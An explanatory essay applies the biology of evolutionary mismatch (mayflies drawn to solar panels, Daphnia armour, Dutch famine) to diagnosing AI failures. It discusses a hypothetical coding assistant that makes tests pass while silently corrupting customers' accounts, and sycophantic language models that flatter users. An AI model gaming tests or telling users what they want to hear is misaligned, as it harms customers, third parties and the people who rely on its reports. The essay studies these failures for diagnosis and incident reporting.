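# Evolutionary mismatch and the diagnosis of AI failures

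## Adaptation, malfunction and mismatch

In evolutionary biology, a mismatch occurs when a trait that evolved in one environment does harm in another, although nothing in the organism has broken. Biologists use the idea to explain why some diseases have become common and why many species cope badly with landscapes that people have altered. It may also apply to some failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which acquire their behaviour in training and are then used in different conditions. Insects that lay their eggs on solar panels are one of the clearest biological cases.

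### Insects and solar panels

Mayflies, caddisflies and many other insects spend their early lives in water, so the females have to find water before they lay their eggs. They find it by the light it reflects. Sunlight vibrates in every plane, but a smooth surface such as a pond reflects mostly light that vibrates horizontally, which is called horizontally polarized light. Water is by far the strongest natural source of this light, according to *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels* (Száz, Mihályi and colleagues, 2016), so the cue was dependable until there were asphalt roads and glass buildings. Natural waters polarize roughly 30 to 80 percent of the light they reflect, but *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* (Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 to 100 percent for some artificial surfaces. The paper adds that preferring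 the strongest polarizer may once have been useful, since deep, calm water polarizes light more strongly than rippled water does. The same preference can now lead a mayfly to choose a solar panel over a lake.

In 2010 the Hungarian biophysicist Gábor Horváth and colleagues tested this explanation. They measured how strongly various surfaces polarize light, and found that solar cells and black plastic sheeting polarize it more strongly than water. They then put pairs of surfaces in front of wild insects and counted arrivals. In each pair one surface was plain black and the other had white borders or white lines, which do not polarize light. A summary of the study on a Czech environmental website, Enviweb's *Reducing the potential 'ecological trap' of solar panels*, gives the ratios, that is, how many times more insects came to the plain surface than to the one with white on it:

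| Insects | Shiny black test surface, plain against white-partitioned | Solar panel, plain against white-gridded |
|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | 16.7 | 6.6 |
| Caddisflies | 26.5 | no figure |
| Long-legged flies | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Horseflies (touchdowns) | no figure | 8.7 |

The result has since become a textbook case, largely through *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial by philosophers and evolutionary biologists. The tutorial reports that adding white borders made solar panels 10 to 26 times less attractive. That range matches the black test surfaces. For the panels themselves the reduction was three- to ninefold, which is still large for a few white lines that lower the panel's output by about 1.8 percent.

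There is less evidence that the panels harm insects than that they attract them. Horváth and colleagues counted arrivals and did not measure lost offspring. Lloyd and colleagues write that the insects laid eggs on the panels. Száz and colleagues (2016), a group that includes Horváth, write that aquatic insects prefer such surfaces even when suitable water is nearby, and that the eggs die there. Yet in that group's own trials, horseflies, mayflies and midges came to the test surfaces but laid no eggs on them. No one disputes that eggs laid on hot glass die, but it is uncertain how many are laid there, and Forgan and colleagues call the effect on populations unclear.

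The remedy worked before anyone had established exactly which cue the insects respond to, and there is still some doubt about it. Lloyd and colleagues infer that the insects evolved to look for large bodies of water, so that a panel cut into small patches no longer triggers the response. Forgan and colleagues tested this beside the Shenandoah River in Virginia. They set out oil-filled black trays with white lines over 0, 2.2, 6.5 or 11 percent of the surface, and arranged the lines so that they either cut the black area into separate patches or left it connected. Long-legged flies made up 531 of the 810 flies they caught. Trays with 2.2 percent white caught on average 57.6 percent fewer of these flies than trays without lines, and it made no measurable difference whether the lines cut up the surface. Forgan and colleagues conclude that the flies respond to the overall share of polarized light.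 That is plausible, but among the trays with lines, the share of white had no significant effect either, so most of the evidence comes from the contrast between some white and none. For the remaining aquatic flies, cutting up the surface lowered catches at 2.2 percent white and raised them at 6.5 percent, which doesn't fit either hypothesis well.

### Trait, function, malfunction

The *trait* is the feature under examination, here the mayfly's tendency to fly towards strongly polarizing surfaces and lay eggs on them. A trait's *selected effect* is whatever it did in the past that explains why natural selection kept it. Females with this tendency reached water, their eggs hatched, and their offspring inherited the tendency, so its selected effect is to bring females to water. Many philosophers of biology equate a trait's function with its selected effect. On this view, pumping blood is a function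 of the heart and making a thumping sound is not, because only the pumping helped ancestors to survive and breed. Since function depends on past effects, the tendency to seek polarized light still has the function of bringing females to water when a mayfly is standing on glass.

A *malfunction* (biologists and philosophers of medicine more often write "dysfunction") is a part's failure to perform its proximal function, the selected effect that it achieves more or less on its own. A mayfly whose damaged eyes cause it to fly straight over a pond has a malfunction, and it may die without offspring. A mayfly on a solar panel may also die without offspring, but it has no malfunction, because its eyes register polarized light, its nervous system steers it towards the strongest source, and every other part also does what it did in the ancestors that bred successfully.

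That is because a mismatch is a relation between a trait and two environments. The trait does worse in its actual environment than in some *reference environment*, usually the one that shaped it. *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, by the philosophers of biology Bourrat and Griffiths, lists what any claim of mismatch must specify: a biological unit such as a gene or an organism, an actual environment, a reference environment, and a measure of success by which the unit does better in the reference environment than in the actual one. For the insects, the measure is reproduction, the reference environment is a landscape in which water was the only strong polarizer, and the actual environment contains panels.

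Biologists described evolutionary mismatch well before they had a word for it. In 1942 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote of "evolutionary traps", in which organisms are unable to adapt to changed conditions. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that a "thrifty genotype", a set of genes suited to an ancestral food supply, explains the rise of type 2 diabetes among people on modern diets. *Evolutionary mismatch* (Manus 2018) gives the current version of the argument, which is that selection favoured bodies that extract and store energy efficiently where the food supply was unreliable, and that the same ability leads to weight gain where calories are cheap and work is sedentary. In 1969 the psychologist John Bowlby named the past conditions the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" and argued that no civilised environment conforms to it. According to Bourrat and Griffiths,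 the word "mismatch" first appeared in this sense in a 1988 paper by Eaton and colleagues, and two founders of evolutionary medicine, George Williams and Randolph Nesse, took it up in 1991. About a decade later the ethologist Patrick Bateson applied the word to cases in which the conditions that shaped a trait lie within a single lifetime. For example, a fetus whose mother is short of food may develop a body fit for scarcity and then grow up amid plenty.

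Bateson's extension makes mismatch less dependent on natural selection acting on genes. Lloyd and colleagues go further by counting cultural evolution among the processes that can leave people badly fitted to their surroundings. If mismatch requires only a process that shapes a trait under one set of conditions and a later change in those conditions, then training an AI system could produce it too.

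### Training, deployment and distribution shift

An AI system of the kind now in wide use is a program with an enormous number of adjustable values, its *parameters*. Engineers *train* the system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. The system produces an output, such as the next word of a text, a move in a game or an answer to a question. A scoring rule rates the output, and an automatic procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After a vast number of repetitions, the system fairly reliably does the sort of thing that scored well. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, and then on the scores that people or other programs give its answers.

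A behaviour that training produces has something like a selected effect, meaning the effect it had during training that explains why training kept it. The analogy is only partial, because natural selection works through differences in how many offspring rival organisms leave, whereas training usually adjusts a single system directly, with no population and no inheritance. The comparison is still worth trying because both processes leave behind dispositions that worked under past conditions, and future conditions cannot influence either process.

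*Deployment* is the release of a trained system for actual use. Developers commonly stop changing a system's parameters once it is deployed, or change them only in occasional updates, so it meets new situations with dispositions formed in older ones. A language model can adjust somewhat by using new information in the text it is given, whereas a mayfly that mistakes a solar panel for water cannot. But training also shaped how the model uses that information.

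A system's training *distribution* is the range of possible inputs in its training and how often each occurs. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters afterwards. Some shifts are obvious, as when a program that learned to read chest X-rays from one hospital receives images from another hospital's scanner. Others are much harder to spot because each input looks familiar, but two things that always occurred together in training no longer do. Similarly, polarized light stopped being a reliable sign of water when people began to build with asphalt and glass.

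*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system keeps its skills after a distribution shift but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, one that had earned good results in training.

### The question

Researchers have produced goal misgeneralization in simple game-playing agents, but a hypothetical case closer to everyday use shows the difficulty. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on exercises that each come with a complete set of automated tests. In these exercises, any program that passes the tests is correct, so writing correct programs and making tests pass always earn the same score. Customers then use the assistant on their own software, which has few tests, some of them out of date. The assistant writes code that passes every test but silently corrupts a customer's accounts.

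One engineer might say that the assistant is working as trained, since it earned its score by making tests pass and it still makes them pass. A colleague might call it a malfunction, since the company built the assistant to write correct programs and it has not written one. They could agree on every fact and still disagree, because the first engineer is judging the assistant by its training history and the second by its designers' intentions. A biologist who knew about the mayflies might say instead that the behaviour is intact and the harm comes from a change in what passing the tests indicates. So when a trained behaviour does harm after deployment, is the system working as trained, malfunctioning, or in a third condition that neither phrase describes?

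An obvious weakness of this suggestion is that the correct solutions in the exercises were always the ones that passed the tests, so the training scores alone are not enough to tell whether the behaviour was "for" correctness or for passing. If it was for correctness, the second engineer has a better case than the comparison with mayflies suggests. Biologists face a similar problem, since ancestral insects never needed to distinguish polarized light from water.

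Other failures would raise no such puzzle. If the tests in the exercises had let wrong programs earn full marks, the fault would lie in the training signal (*reward misspecification*), and the assistant could have learned to exploit it without any change of surroundings. If the assistant had produced gibberish in an unfamiliar programming language, it would have lost its competence there (*capability misgeneralization*). If a storage fault had scrambled its parameters, the failure would clearly be a malfunction.

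The choice of description matters for repair because it affects where engineers look for the cause. After a malfunction, they look for the broken part and restore it. They would find no such part in the coding assistant, which would still pass all its original exercises. In the solar panel case, researchers altered the panels rather than the mayflies. The equivalent for the assistant might be to keep it away from software with poor tests, or to train it further on such software. Knowing that the environment is at fault does not make the remedy easy, though. Száz and colleagues tried an anti-reflective coating, reasonably expecting that less reflected light would mislead fewer insects. It reduced the number of horseflies in sunshine, but it did not reduce the number of midges, and mayflies preferred the coated surface under overcast skies.

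The other reason is incident reporting, where rules and forms often rely on the word "malfunction". The European Union's AI Act, for example, includes it in its definition of a serious incident. A developer might investigate the coding assistant, find every component in order and record that no malfunction occurred. That would be true in the biologist's sense of the word, but the failure might then be recorded as a customer's mistake or not recorded at all. Recording a malfunction would also be unhelpful, because the word suggests a defect that a patch will remove, and other customers with out-of-date tests would learn nothing about their own exposure. To help them, the report would have to describe the conditions under which the assistant learned its behaviour and the conditions under which that behaviour did harm.

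## Stating the claim: the trait, the two environments and the harm

Nobody can check a claim of mismatch until its author has specified the trait, the environments and what counts as doing well, and these are rarely as obvious as they were for mayflies and solar panels. Sceptics often dismiss mismatch explanations of human disease as "just-so stories" about the Stone Age. Lloyd and colleagues reply that a just-so story is an untested hypothesis, which researchers can test once they have specified its parts.

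### A formula and a list of evidence

Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, reduce the schema from their earlier paper to one comparison. A trait $P$ is mismatched to its actual environment $E_m$ if

$f(P, E_m) < f(P, E_r)$

where $E_r$ is the reference environment and $f$ is the measure of success, or utility function. The same $f$ has to appear on both sides. Here is the formula filled in for an organism that Lloyd and colleagues discuss and for the hypothetical coding assistant, which learned to write code that passes tests.

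| Term | Island birds | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | a bird species on a remote island | one trained system |
| Trait, $P$ | lack of fear of mammals | writing code that passes whatever tests there are |
| Reference environment, $E_r$ | the island before mammalian predators arrived | training exercises with complete tests |
| Actual environment, $E_m$ | the island with mammalian predators | customers' software, with few tests, some out of date |
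| Measure, $f$ | expected number of offspring | share of programs that do what the customer needs |

The birds' fearlessness may once have been useful, because a bird that never flees has more time for other things. It may also have been a neutral trait that spread through accumulated mutations once no predator was killing the fearless birds. Lloyd and colleagues count it as a mismatch either way. Their concept is therefore broader than the older terms "adaptive lag" and "adaptive trap", which assume that the trait was once an adaptation. It also lets an engineer check whether a behaviour does worse after deployment without first determining what training selected it for.

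Taken literally, the formula also covers bad luck. Bourrat and Griffiths borrow an old philosophical example in which a falling tree crushes one of two identical organisms. The crushed organism does worse in its surroundings than its twin does elsewhere, but this is not a mismatch, because its traits had nothing to do with the accident. For evolutionary mismatch they therefore take $f$ to be *expected fitness*, the average number of offspring an organism would have across the conditions its population meets, weighted by how often each occurs. *Realised fitness* is the number it actually has. The assistant's counterpart to expected fitness is its average success over many customers' jobs, so one corrupted account is weak evidence of a mismatch by itself.

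Bourrat and Griffiths add a condition that the formula lacks, that the change in the environment has exceeded the organism's capacity to adapt. With this condition, mismatch explains why the organism does badly, instead of just labelling the fact that it does. The organism adapted to one environment and has not yet adapted to another. An assistant that detected the outdated tests and asked the customer about them would have coped with the change, so it would not count as mismatched.

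As for evidence, Lloyd and colleagues require the following of a well-established case:

- a specified population and a specified trait;
- evidence that the trait goes with harm in the present environment, and a mechanism that links the two;
- evidence that the trait existed in the ancestral environment;
- if the claim is that the trait was adaptive there, evidence that it promoted fitness, and a mechanism for that too;
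- ideally, some evidence that the trait is heritable.

They treat confirmation as a matter of degree, so a case with half of these is suggestive and further support strengthens it. Heritability is the least essential, and Lloyd and colleagues point out that Darwin argued for natural selection without knowing how inheritance works. Heritability is also the only item with no close counterpart in AI. In biology, it helps show that selection could have acted on the trait. For an AI system, one would instead ask whether training produced the behaviour, because developers also steer their systems with written instructions at the start of each conversation, and a bad instruction can cause trouble even if the training was fine.

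### Which trait?

Atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, is often proposed as a case of mismatch because it is nearly universal among people on modern Western diets and may have been very rare before agriculture. But Lloyd and colleagues argue that the disease cannot be the trait. If ancestral people did not have it, then $f(P, E_r)$ has no value, because a trait that is absent from an environment cannot do well or badly there. They regard the disease as a harmful consequence of an interaction between older traits and parts of the present environment. It is not yet known which traits are involved, but they could include features of digestion or an immune response to compounds in grain or milk.

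RuBisCO, by comparison, is an enzyme that plants and many microbes use to turn carbon dioxide into organic matter. It evolved when the atmosphere contained hardly any oxygen, and it reacts with oxygen in a way that harms the organism. The enzyme existed before oxygen became abundant and still exists now, so both sides of the formula have a value.

For human diseases, researchers often have to look for the trait that stayed constant. Bourrat and Griffiths describe a promising candidate for obesity. Many animals, including humans, appear to regulate their protein intake to a target, and will over- or under-eat fat and carbohydrate to reach it. Suppose someone needs 100 kilocalories of protein. If protein supplies 14 percent of the energy in the available food, that person also eats about 614 kilocalories of fat and carbohydrate. If the share falls to 12.5 percent, they eat 700, an increase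 of 14 percent. This rule would have done little damage when low-protein foods rich in fat and carbohydrate were rare, but it would cause steady overeating now that they are common. In this hypothesis, the trait is the rule and obesity is its result. Bourrat and Griffiths offer it as an illustration and note that the evidence on human obesity is unresolved.

*Sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell users what they would like to hear, raises the same problem as atherosclerosis. The word names a harmful result, so using it in place of $P$ doesn't specify which disposition training produced. One candidate is a disposition to revise an answer when the user objects. That would have worked well in training if the users who objected were mostly right, but it would do harm among users who object to correct answers. Another candidate is a disposition to praise whatever work the user submits.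 If the people who scored the answers liked praise, that disposition was already producing flattery in training, and the diagnosis would be reward misspecification, which requires no change of environment.

The word may also cover more than one disposition. Adult lactose tolerance, for example, evolved at least twice in humans, in Europe and in Africa, and has a different genetic basis in each. Lloyd and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because separate populations seldom acquire the same mutations. Two language models that flatter their users could likewise have learned to do so for unrelated reasons, in which case a claim about one would not apply to the other.

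### Which reference environment?

John Bowlby's "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" sounds like a single place and time, and in popular accounts it is the African savanna of the hunter-gatherers. The philosopher David Buller, among others, objected that a species can occupy many environments while a trait evolves, so there is no single setting to compare with the present. A second objection comes from work on *niche construction*, the ways organisms alter their own surroundings. If a population changes its environment as it evolves, it isn't adapting to a fixed one.

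Bourrat and Griffiths reply that these objections fit some evolutionary psychology better than they fit evolutionary medicine. In the models, the ancestral environment is a set of parameters, and the value of each is a weighted sum of the conditions the organisms experienced over the period that explains the trait. If a population spent three quarters of its history in lowlands and one quarter in mountains, its value for available oxygen would fall between the lowland and mountain values, closer to the lowland one. Niche construction makes the calculation harder because the order of the environments then depends on the population itself, but modellers can couple the equations for the population with those for its environment. Some cases need little calculation. Nearly all humans carried intestinal worms until recently, and the worms have almost disappeared in rich countries, so both the old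 and new values are clear.

The human ancestral environment therefore differs from trait to trait, and Lloyd and colleagues say that researchers must define it separately for each one. The relevant periods vary enormously. Some genes that affect human appetite are so old that nematode worms share them. Parts of human digestion may reflect the mostly vegetarian diet of early primates, or the cooked food of later ancestors, or a few thousand years of farming.

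A weighted average can still leave out variation, which is often what matters. Lloyd and colleagues give the example of skin. Constant equatorial sun led to dark skin as a fixed trait, whereas seasonal sun led to skin that tans. An office worker who spends eleven months indoors and then two weeks on a beach might get an ordinary amount of sunlight over the year but still burn, because ancestral skin was seldom exposed to sun in that pattern. For plastic traits, which respond to conditions, the reference environment has to include how conditions varied and in what order.

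Training data suit this treatment unusually well, because developers choose the proportions in which they mix sources, so the weights are actual numbers. But the answer again differs by trait. The coding assistant's habit of passing tests comes from the exercises, its manners probably come from conversations that people scored, and its grammar comes from the enormous body of text on which it first trained. If $E_r$ is the whole of training, almost nothing a customer does will look new, because the text contains a little of everything, but if it is a single batch of exercises, every customer will look new. An analyst could therefore produce or remove a mismatch just by changing what counts as $E_r$, so the choice needs a reason, and the best one is evidence about which part of training formed the behaviour.

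Niche construction also has a counterpart in *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns by acting and receiving scores, because the system's own actions determine which situations it meets next. An agent that learns early to avoid a certain kind of task will get little training on it, whatever mixture of tasks the designers chose. The reference environment is then the one the agent encountered, which can differ a good deal from the one the designers built.

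The philosopher Rick Morris would do without history. Morris (2018), in *Stranger in a strange land*, proposes that the reference environment is the optimal one, in which the organism's fitness is as high as it can possibly be. The formula becomes

$f(P, E_m) < \max_E f(P, E)$

where the right-hand side is the best result the organism could achieve anywhere. This avoids every quarrel about the savanna. But almost no organism lives in its optimal environment, so almost every organism turns out to be mismatched. Bourrat and Griffiths point to rainforests, which grow on soil poor in nitrogen and would grow better with fertiliser. On Morris's definition they are badly mismatched to the ground with which they evolved. Morris anticipated the objection and accepts the consequence. He adds that most variables reach a ceiling beyond which more does not help, so the optimum need not be an impossible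 paradise.

The more serious objection from Bourrat and Griffiths is that the definition stops mismatch from explaining anything. If "mismatched" only means "not in the best possible environment", it is circular to say that an organism does badly because of a mismatch. That seems right for diagnosis, including the diagnosis of AI failures. An engineer who wants to know why the assistant corrupted the accounts learns nothing from hearing that it would have done better with perfectly tested software. Morris's comparison is more useful for deciding where to deploy a system, which depends on where it does best rather than how it came to be that way.

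### How long did the trait have to adapt?

Organisms adjust to their surroundings at several speeds. People who move to high altitude acclimatize reversibly within their lifetimes, people who grow up there develop differently, and populations that have lived there long enough have evolved genetic differences. The anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa arranged such responses on a continuum from natural selection, the slowest, to the body's moment-by-moment regulation, the fastest. A mismatch can arise at any of these speeds. Bourrat and Griffiths distinguish evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch, but allow that the continuum could be divided more finely.

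Bourrat and Griffiths illustrate developmental mismatch with the water flea *Daphnia*. A young flea that detects chemical traces of predators grows defensive armour, using resources that could have gone to reproduction. If it then finds itself in a pool without predators, the armour is wasted. This can happen in two ways. In a *simple* developmental mismatch, the ancestral environment is "normal but noisy". The trace usually predicts predators but is occasionally wrong, so a few fleas grow the wrong body. In an *evolutionary* developmental mismatch, the environment has changed so that the trace no longer predicts predators, and most fleas grow the wrong body because natural selection has not adapted them to the change.

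An example with invented numbers makes the difference clearer and also shows a weakness in the formula. Suppose an armoured flea has 6 offspring among predators and 7 without them, and an unarmoured flea has 2 among predators and 10 without them. In the old ponds, nine out of ten fleas that detect the trace do face predators. Growing armour then yields 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 6.1 offspring on average, against 2.8 for not growing it. Armour is the right response, although one flea in ten would have had three more offspring without it. Now suppose that something else in the water starts to produce the same trace, and only two in ten fleas that detect it face predators. Armour now yields 6.8 and no armour yields 8.4, so growing armour has become a mistake. Yet 6.8 is *more* than 6.1, because fleas have more offspring when there are fewer predators, with or without armour. By the formula as written,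 there is therefore no mismatch.

The formula compares one body in two pools, but the reason for calling the armour a waste is a comparison of two bodies in the same pool. The simplest repair is to let $f$ be success relative to the available alternative. That ratio falls, as it should, from about 2.2 (6.1 to 2.8) in the old ponds to about 0.8 (6.8 to 8.4) in the new ones. Anyone assessing an AI system should make the same correction. If customers' jobs are easier on average than the training exercises, the assistant's success rate may rise after deployment even though its habit of chasing tests makes it less successful than it would otherwise be. Only a comparison with a version of the system without the habit will reveal the harm.

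The best-known developmental case in humans is the Dutch famine. Near the end of the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands imposed a famine that lasted seven months. Decades later, adults who had been in the womb at the time developed diet-related diseases at a higher rate than people born earlier or later. Hunger may have damaged the fetuses by disrupting normal development, or they may have responded normally to scarcity and later had plenty of food, as in Bateson's example. Lloyd and colleagues favour the second explanation because food supply early in life used to be a good predictor of food supply later, and during the famine it was not.

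Bourrat and Griffiths object that these two options do not cover every case. Even when the prediction is as good as it can be, some fetuses will predict wrongly without any disruption or change in the pattern of food supply. Such errors hardly affect the Dutch case, in which a whole cohort received the same misleading signal, but they could account for many individual differences in health elsewhere. *Two Different Mismatches*, a review of both kinds of mismatch for psychologists, adds that genetic and epigenetic differences make some people more susceptible than others to the effects of their rearing.

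Physiological mismatch is quicker still. An animal whose stress hormone cortisol rises at signs of danger ends up slightly worse off each time the danger turns out not to exist. A well-adapted alarm will often go off falsely, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. The physician Randolph Nesse called this the smoke detector principle.

These timescales correspond loosely to stages in the history of a language model. *Pretraining*, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, resembles evolution, later training on scored answers resembles development, and adjustment within a conversation resembles physiology. The comparison is a useful reminder that a behaviour may have formed at any stage and that each stage has its own reference environment, but two differences limit it. A fetus responds to hunger with a mechanism that natural selection shaped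 for that purpose, whereas nothing in pretraining rewards a model for responding well to later training. Development also leaves the genes largely unchanged, so each generation starts afresh, but later training alters the same parameters that pretraining set.

Adjustment within a conversation is closer to the water flea case than either training stage is, because training shaped that adjustment and the model commits itself based on early, imperfect cues. A medical assistant might learn to leave out basic warnings when a user writes in clinical shorthand, because in training those users were nearly always doctors. Some patients pick up the shorthand from their own records, so the assistant will sometimes leave out warnings they need. If it misjudges one shorthand user in fifty both during training and after deployment, it is following a sensible rule based on an imperfect cue, as the unlucky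 flea did. If the rate after deployment is one in five, the shorthand has become a less reliable sign that the user is a doctor. A single bad conversation looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the two rates. The comparison has to be for the same kind of user, since a product that attracts more patients will see more errors whether or not the cue has changed for anyone.

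### Harm, and to whom?

Evolutionary medicine measures success as fitness, but patients care about health, and a change can harm one without harming the other. *Be fruitful and multiply* (Morris, 2019) gives three examples. The primate ancestors of humans lost the ability to make vitamin C, presumably because their food was full of it, so sailors without fruit got scurvy. Someone who dies of scurvy at twenty loses both health and fitness. But short-sightedness, which some researchers attribute to modern diets, may not reduce the number of children people have where they can buy glasses. Breast cancer often occurs after a woman has had all her children. One hypothesis is that modern women have many more menstrual cycles than forager women, who by one estimate may have had fewer than a hundred, and that each cycle brings some risk. If that is right, the change of environment does serious harm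 with perhaps very little effect on fitness.

Morris concludes that researchers should treat mismatch as a heuristic for finding treatments and should not assume that it explains the disease. Lloyd and colleagues are more permissive and let $f$ be either fitness or welfare, so a disease of old age can count as a mismatch. Bourrat and Griffiths accept that $f$ could be something other than fitness, but report that scientific definitions in the field consistently use fitness. Fitness is surely the right measure for explaining why natural selection left a vulnerability in place, but not for deciding whether something has gone wrong that is worth fixing.

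Researchers also disagree about whether harm belongs in the definition. Lloyd and colleagues restrict the word to detrimental cases, so a trait that does equally well or better in a new environment is not mismatched. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas proposed in 2016 that a mismatch is any deviation in the environment that stops a trait from producing its selected effects or makes it worse at producing them, whether or not the organism suffers. His example is mice in a house with no cats, where their mechanisms for escaping cats go unused and the mice are better off.

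Bourrat and Griffiths reply that such mice are coping very well. They are less frightened, their offspring grow up calmer and more exploratory, and houses with and without cats have always been part of the world of mice. Bourrat and Griffiths also apply Cofnas's definition to diet. An animal that lives on one new food containing exactly the right nutrients has no use for its evolved rules about balancing foods, so by this definition it is severely mismatched even though it is in excellent health. That is a strong argument against using the neutral definition in medicine. Cofnas's condition may still be worth recording for AI systems, as a warning. If the coding assistant works on software with no tests at all, its test-passing habit cannot do what it did in training, and it would be sensible to check the results before any customer complains. The diagnosis of mismatch should still wait until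 there is some harm.

A claim of harm has to specify who or what is harmed, and biological fitness can't settle this for AI. A mayfly has fitness whether or not anyone cares about it, but a deployed AI system has no offspring, and once its parameters stop changing, no score affects it. One could substitute a measure such as how long the developer keeps a model in service or how many copies customers run. By such measures, though, a sycophantic model would be extremely fit if users enjoyed its company, even while it gave them bad advice. Biologists could start with fitness, which selection imposes, and only later had to ask about welfare, but anyone applying the idea of mismatch to AI has to choose from the start whose interests count.

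Whether the coding assistant shows a mismatch depends on the choice of $f$. If $f$ is the share of available tests passed, the assistant does as well for customers as it did in training, and there is no mismatch. If $f$ is the share of programs that do what the customer needs, there is a mismatch. If $f$ is the developer's revenue, the answer could change when the customer discovers the corrupted accounts. Those accounts may also contain other people's money, so the customer's needs are not the only interests at stake. None of these measures is the correct choice of $f$ in the way that fitness is the correct measure for natural selection. An honest claim of mismatch specifies which measure it uses, and it can use several if it reports the result for each separately.

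The claim also has to use the same measure in both environments. It is easy to use the training score for $f(P, E_r)$ and the customer's outcome for $f(P, E_m)$, but then a fall could come entirely from the change of measure. Suppose the tests in the training exercises were sloppy, so that the assistant scored 98 percent although only 70 percent of its programs were correct, and that 70 percent are also correct for customers. Comparing 98 with 70 suggests a mismatch, but the assistant was never any better at writing correct programs, which points to reward misspecification. So somebody has to go back to the training exercises and measure correctness there, independently of the tests.

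### What remains of the past

Researchers who study human evolution cannot go back to the ancestral environment. Lloyd and colleagues list the evidence available instead: geological records of past climates, evidence about which foods and animals were around, comparisons between related species, and the few living populations whose way of life still resembles that of early foragers. This evidence can be surprisingly informative. For example, someone with unusually few fatty deposits for a Western population would have unusually many by the standards of the Trobriand Islands in Melanesia, where people eat a largely traditional diet. Lloyd and colleagues advise caution with such inferences, since living foragers are not unchanged survivors from the past. Researchers can sometimes recreate the supposed ancestral conditions and put organisms into them, but they cannot raise a human who doesn't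 like sugar and fat to see what benefit the liking gave.

Much of an AI system's past environment can still exist as files. A developer that has kept its training data, its scoring rules and saved copies of the system from different points in training can put the finished system back into its reference environment and measure anything there, including things nobody thought to measure at the time. It can also train a second system without one element of the original training. Evolutionary biologists can do this kind of experiment with bacteria and fruit flies, but not with the human past.

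This advantage is limited because most developers of leading systems keep their training data and the details of later training private. An outside researcher who suspects a mismatch therefore has to infer the reference environment from the system's behaviour, much as an anthropologist infers an ancestral environment from a few bones. Even a complete record would leave open whether the coding assistant learned to write correct programs or to pass tests. Information about $E_m$ is often harder to obtain than information about $E_r$. Customers' software and conversations are confidential, so developers may have less access to what their systems do in $E_m$ than to what happened in $E_r$. For the mayflies, $E_m$ was the easier environment to study, because anyone could observe them at the panel.

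## Telling a mismatched trait from a broken one

A trait can do worse in its present environment than in its reference environment because the present environment has damaged it. For example, lead pipes can damage a child's nerves, which then work less well than they would have without lead. This satisfies the inequality that defines a mismatch, but the nerves are broken, and a doctor who treated the child as healthy but in the wrong environment would miss the damage. So an investigator also has to check whether the part itself still works.

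The philosophers of biology Karen Neander, Justin Garson and Harriet Fagerberg worked out a way to ask that question. In *A Domino Theory of Disease* (2024), Fagerberg also uses it to divide mismatches into two kinds.

### The effect nearest the part

By pumping, the hearts of human ancestors circulated blood, which carried oxygen to the brain and so made thought possible. Pumping, circulation, oxygen delivery and thought all helped the ancestors survive and breed, so all four are selected effects of the heart. They differ in how much else has to work. The heart can pump "more or less on its own", as Neander put it, but it needs arteries, veins and enough blood to circulate anything, and lungs as well to deliver oxygen. On Neander's test, a part malfunctions only if it cannot produce the most proximal of its selected effects, which for the heart is pumping.

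Suppose a clot blocks an artery. The heart then fails to supply blood to the tissue beyond the clot, and supplying blood to tissue helps explain why selection kept the heart. But the heart is still pumping, and replacing it would leave the patient no better off because the fault is in the artery.

It isn't always obvious which effect is nearest, because what a part does can be described in finer and finer detail. Fagerberg's rule is to stop at the lowest level where the part still appears as a whole. The level below pumping describes what each ventricle contributes and no longer includes the heart as a whole. Fagerberg and Garson's *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions* offers a check based on the word "by". The heart circulates blood by pumping, but it doesn't pump by doing anything else, so pumping is its nearest effect.

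The most practical reason for stopping at the nearest effect is that it helps identify which part needs repair. Fagerberg and Garson borrow an example from David Buller. If the function of every engine part were to make the car go, every part would have failed whenever the car stalled, and a mechanic would have no reason to replace a faulty timer rather than the crankshaft. Neander made the same point about bodies. When a mammal cannot conceive because her fallopian tubes are blocked, biologists do not say that her ovaries are malfunctioning, even though they are no longer helping to produce a pregnancy.

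A looser test would also find malfunctions almost everywhere, because reproduction is a distal effect of every organ. An animal that never met a mate would have a defective heart, liver and lungs. Fagerberg and Garson raise this objection against John Matthewson and Paul Griffiths, who discussed male glow-worms in towns. The males find females by their light, and even dim artificial light makes the females harder to see. Matthewson and Griffiths count this among four ways things can go wrong for an organism. Fagerberg and Garson read them as calling all four dysfunctions, but admit the text is ambiguous, since Matthewson and Griffiths may have meant the word to cover only the case they call "mechanism failure". Either way, the males' eyes still do what they did in darker places, so on the proximal test they have not malfunctioned.

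Neander held that every effect in the chain is a function, and that the nearest one determines whether the part has malfunctioned. Her successors Fagerberg and Garson deny that the distant effects are functions. The two sides disagree about what a trait is for, but both views lead to the same conclusion about the clot and the fallopian tubes.

### Fuel failure

An intact trait may be unable to perform its proximal function because its environment lacks something the trait depends on. Fagerberg calls this *fuel failure*. The trait depends on some feature of its selective environment, the environment in which traits of that type evolved, and the actual environment differs in that feature. "Fuel" here means any such condition, not only a source of energy. Fagerberg's example is a pair of lungs in a place without breathable air. Lungs and certain muscles have the proximal function of enabling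 breathing, which they cannot do there even though nothing in them is broken.

This fits the test poorly. The lungs are failing to perform their proximal function, so under a strict reading of the definitions they have a malfunction as well as a mismatch. Fagerberg and Garson accept this consequence for hunger and thirst, writing that an environment without food or water causes failures of proximal function and therefore dysfunction.

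Garson had earlier argued the opposite. In a 2019 book he pointed out that an unplugged toaster isn't broken, even though it cannot perform its function, however narrowly one describes that function. He and Fagerberg now reply that the toaster's function is conditional: to heat the coils when someone presses the lever *and* the toaster has electricity. On this view, an unplugged toaster that stays cold is performing its function, while one that heats up in its box in the attic has malfunctioned.

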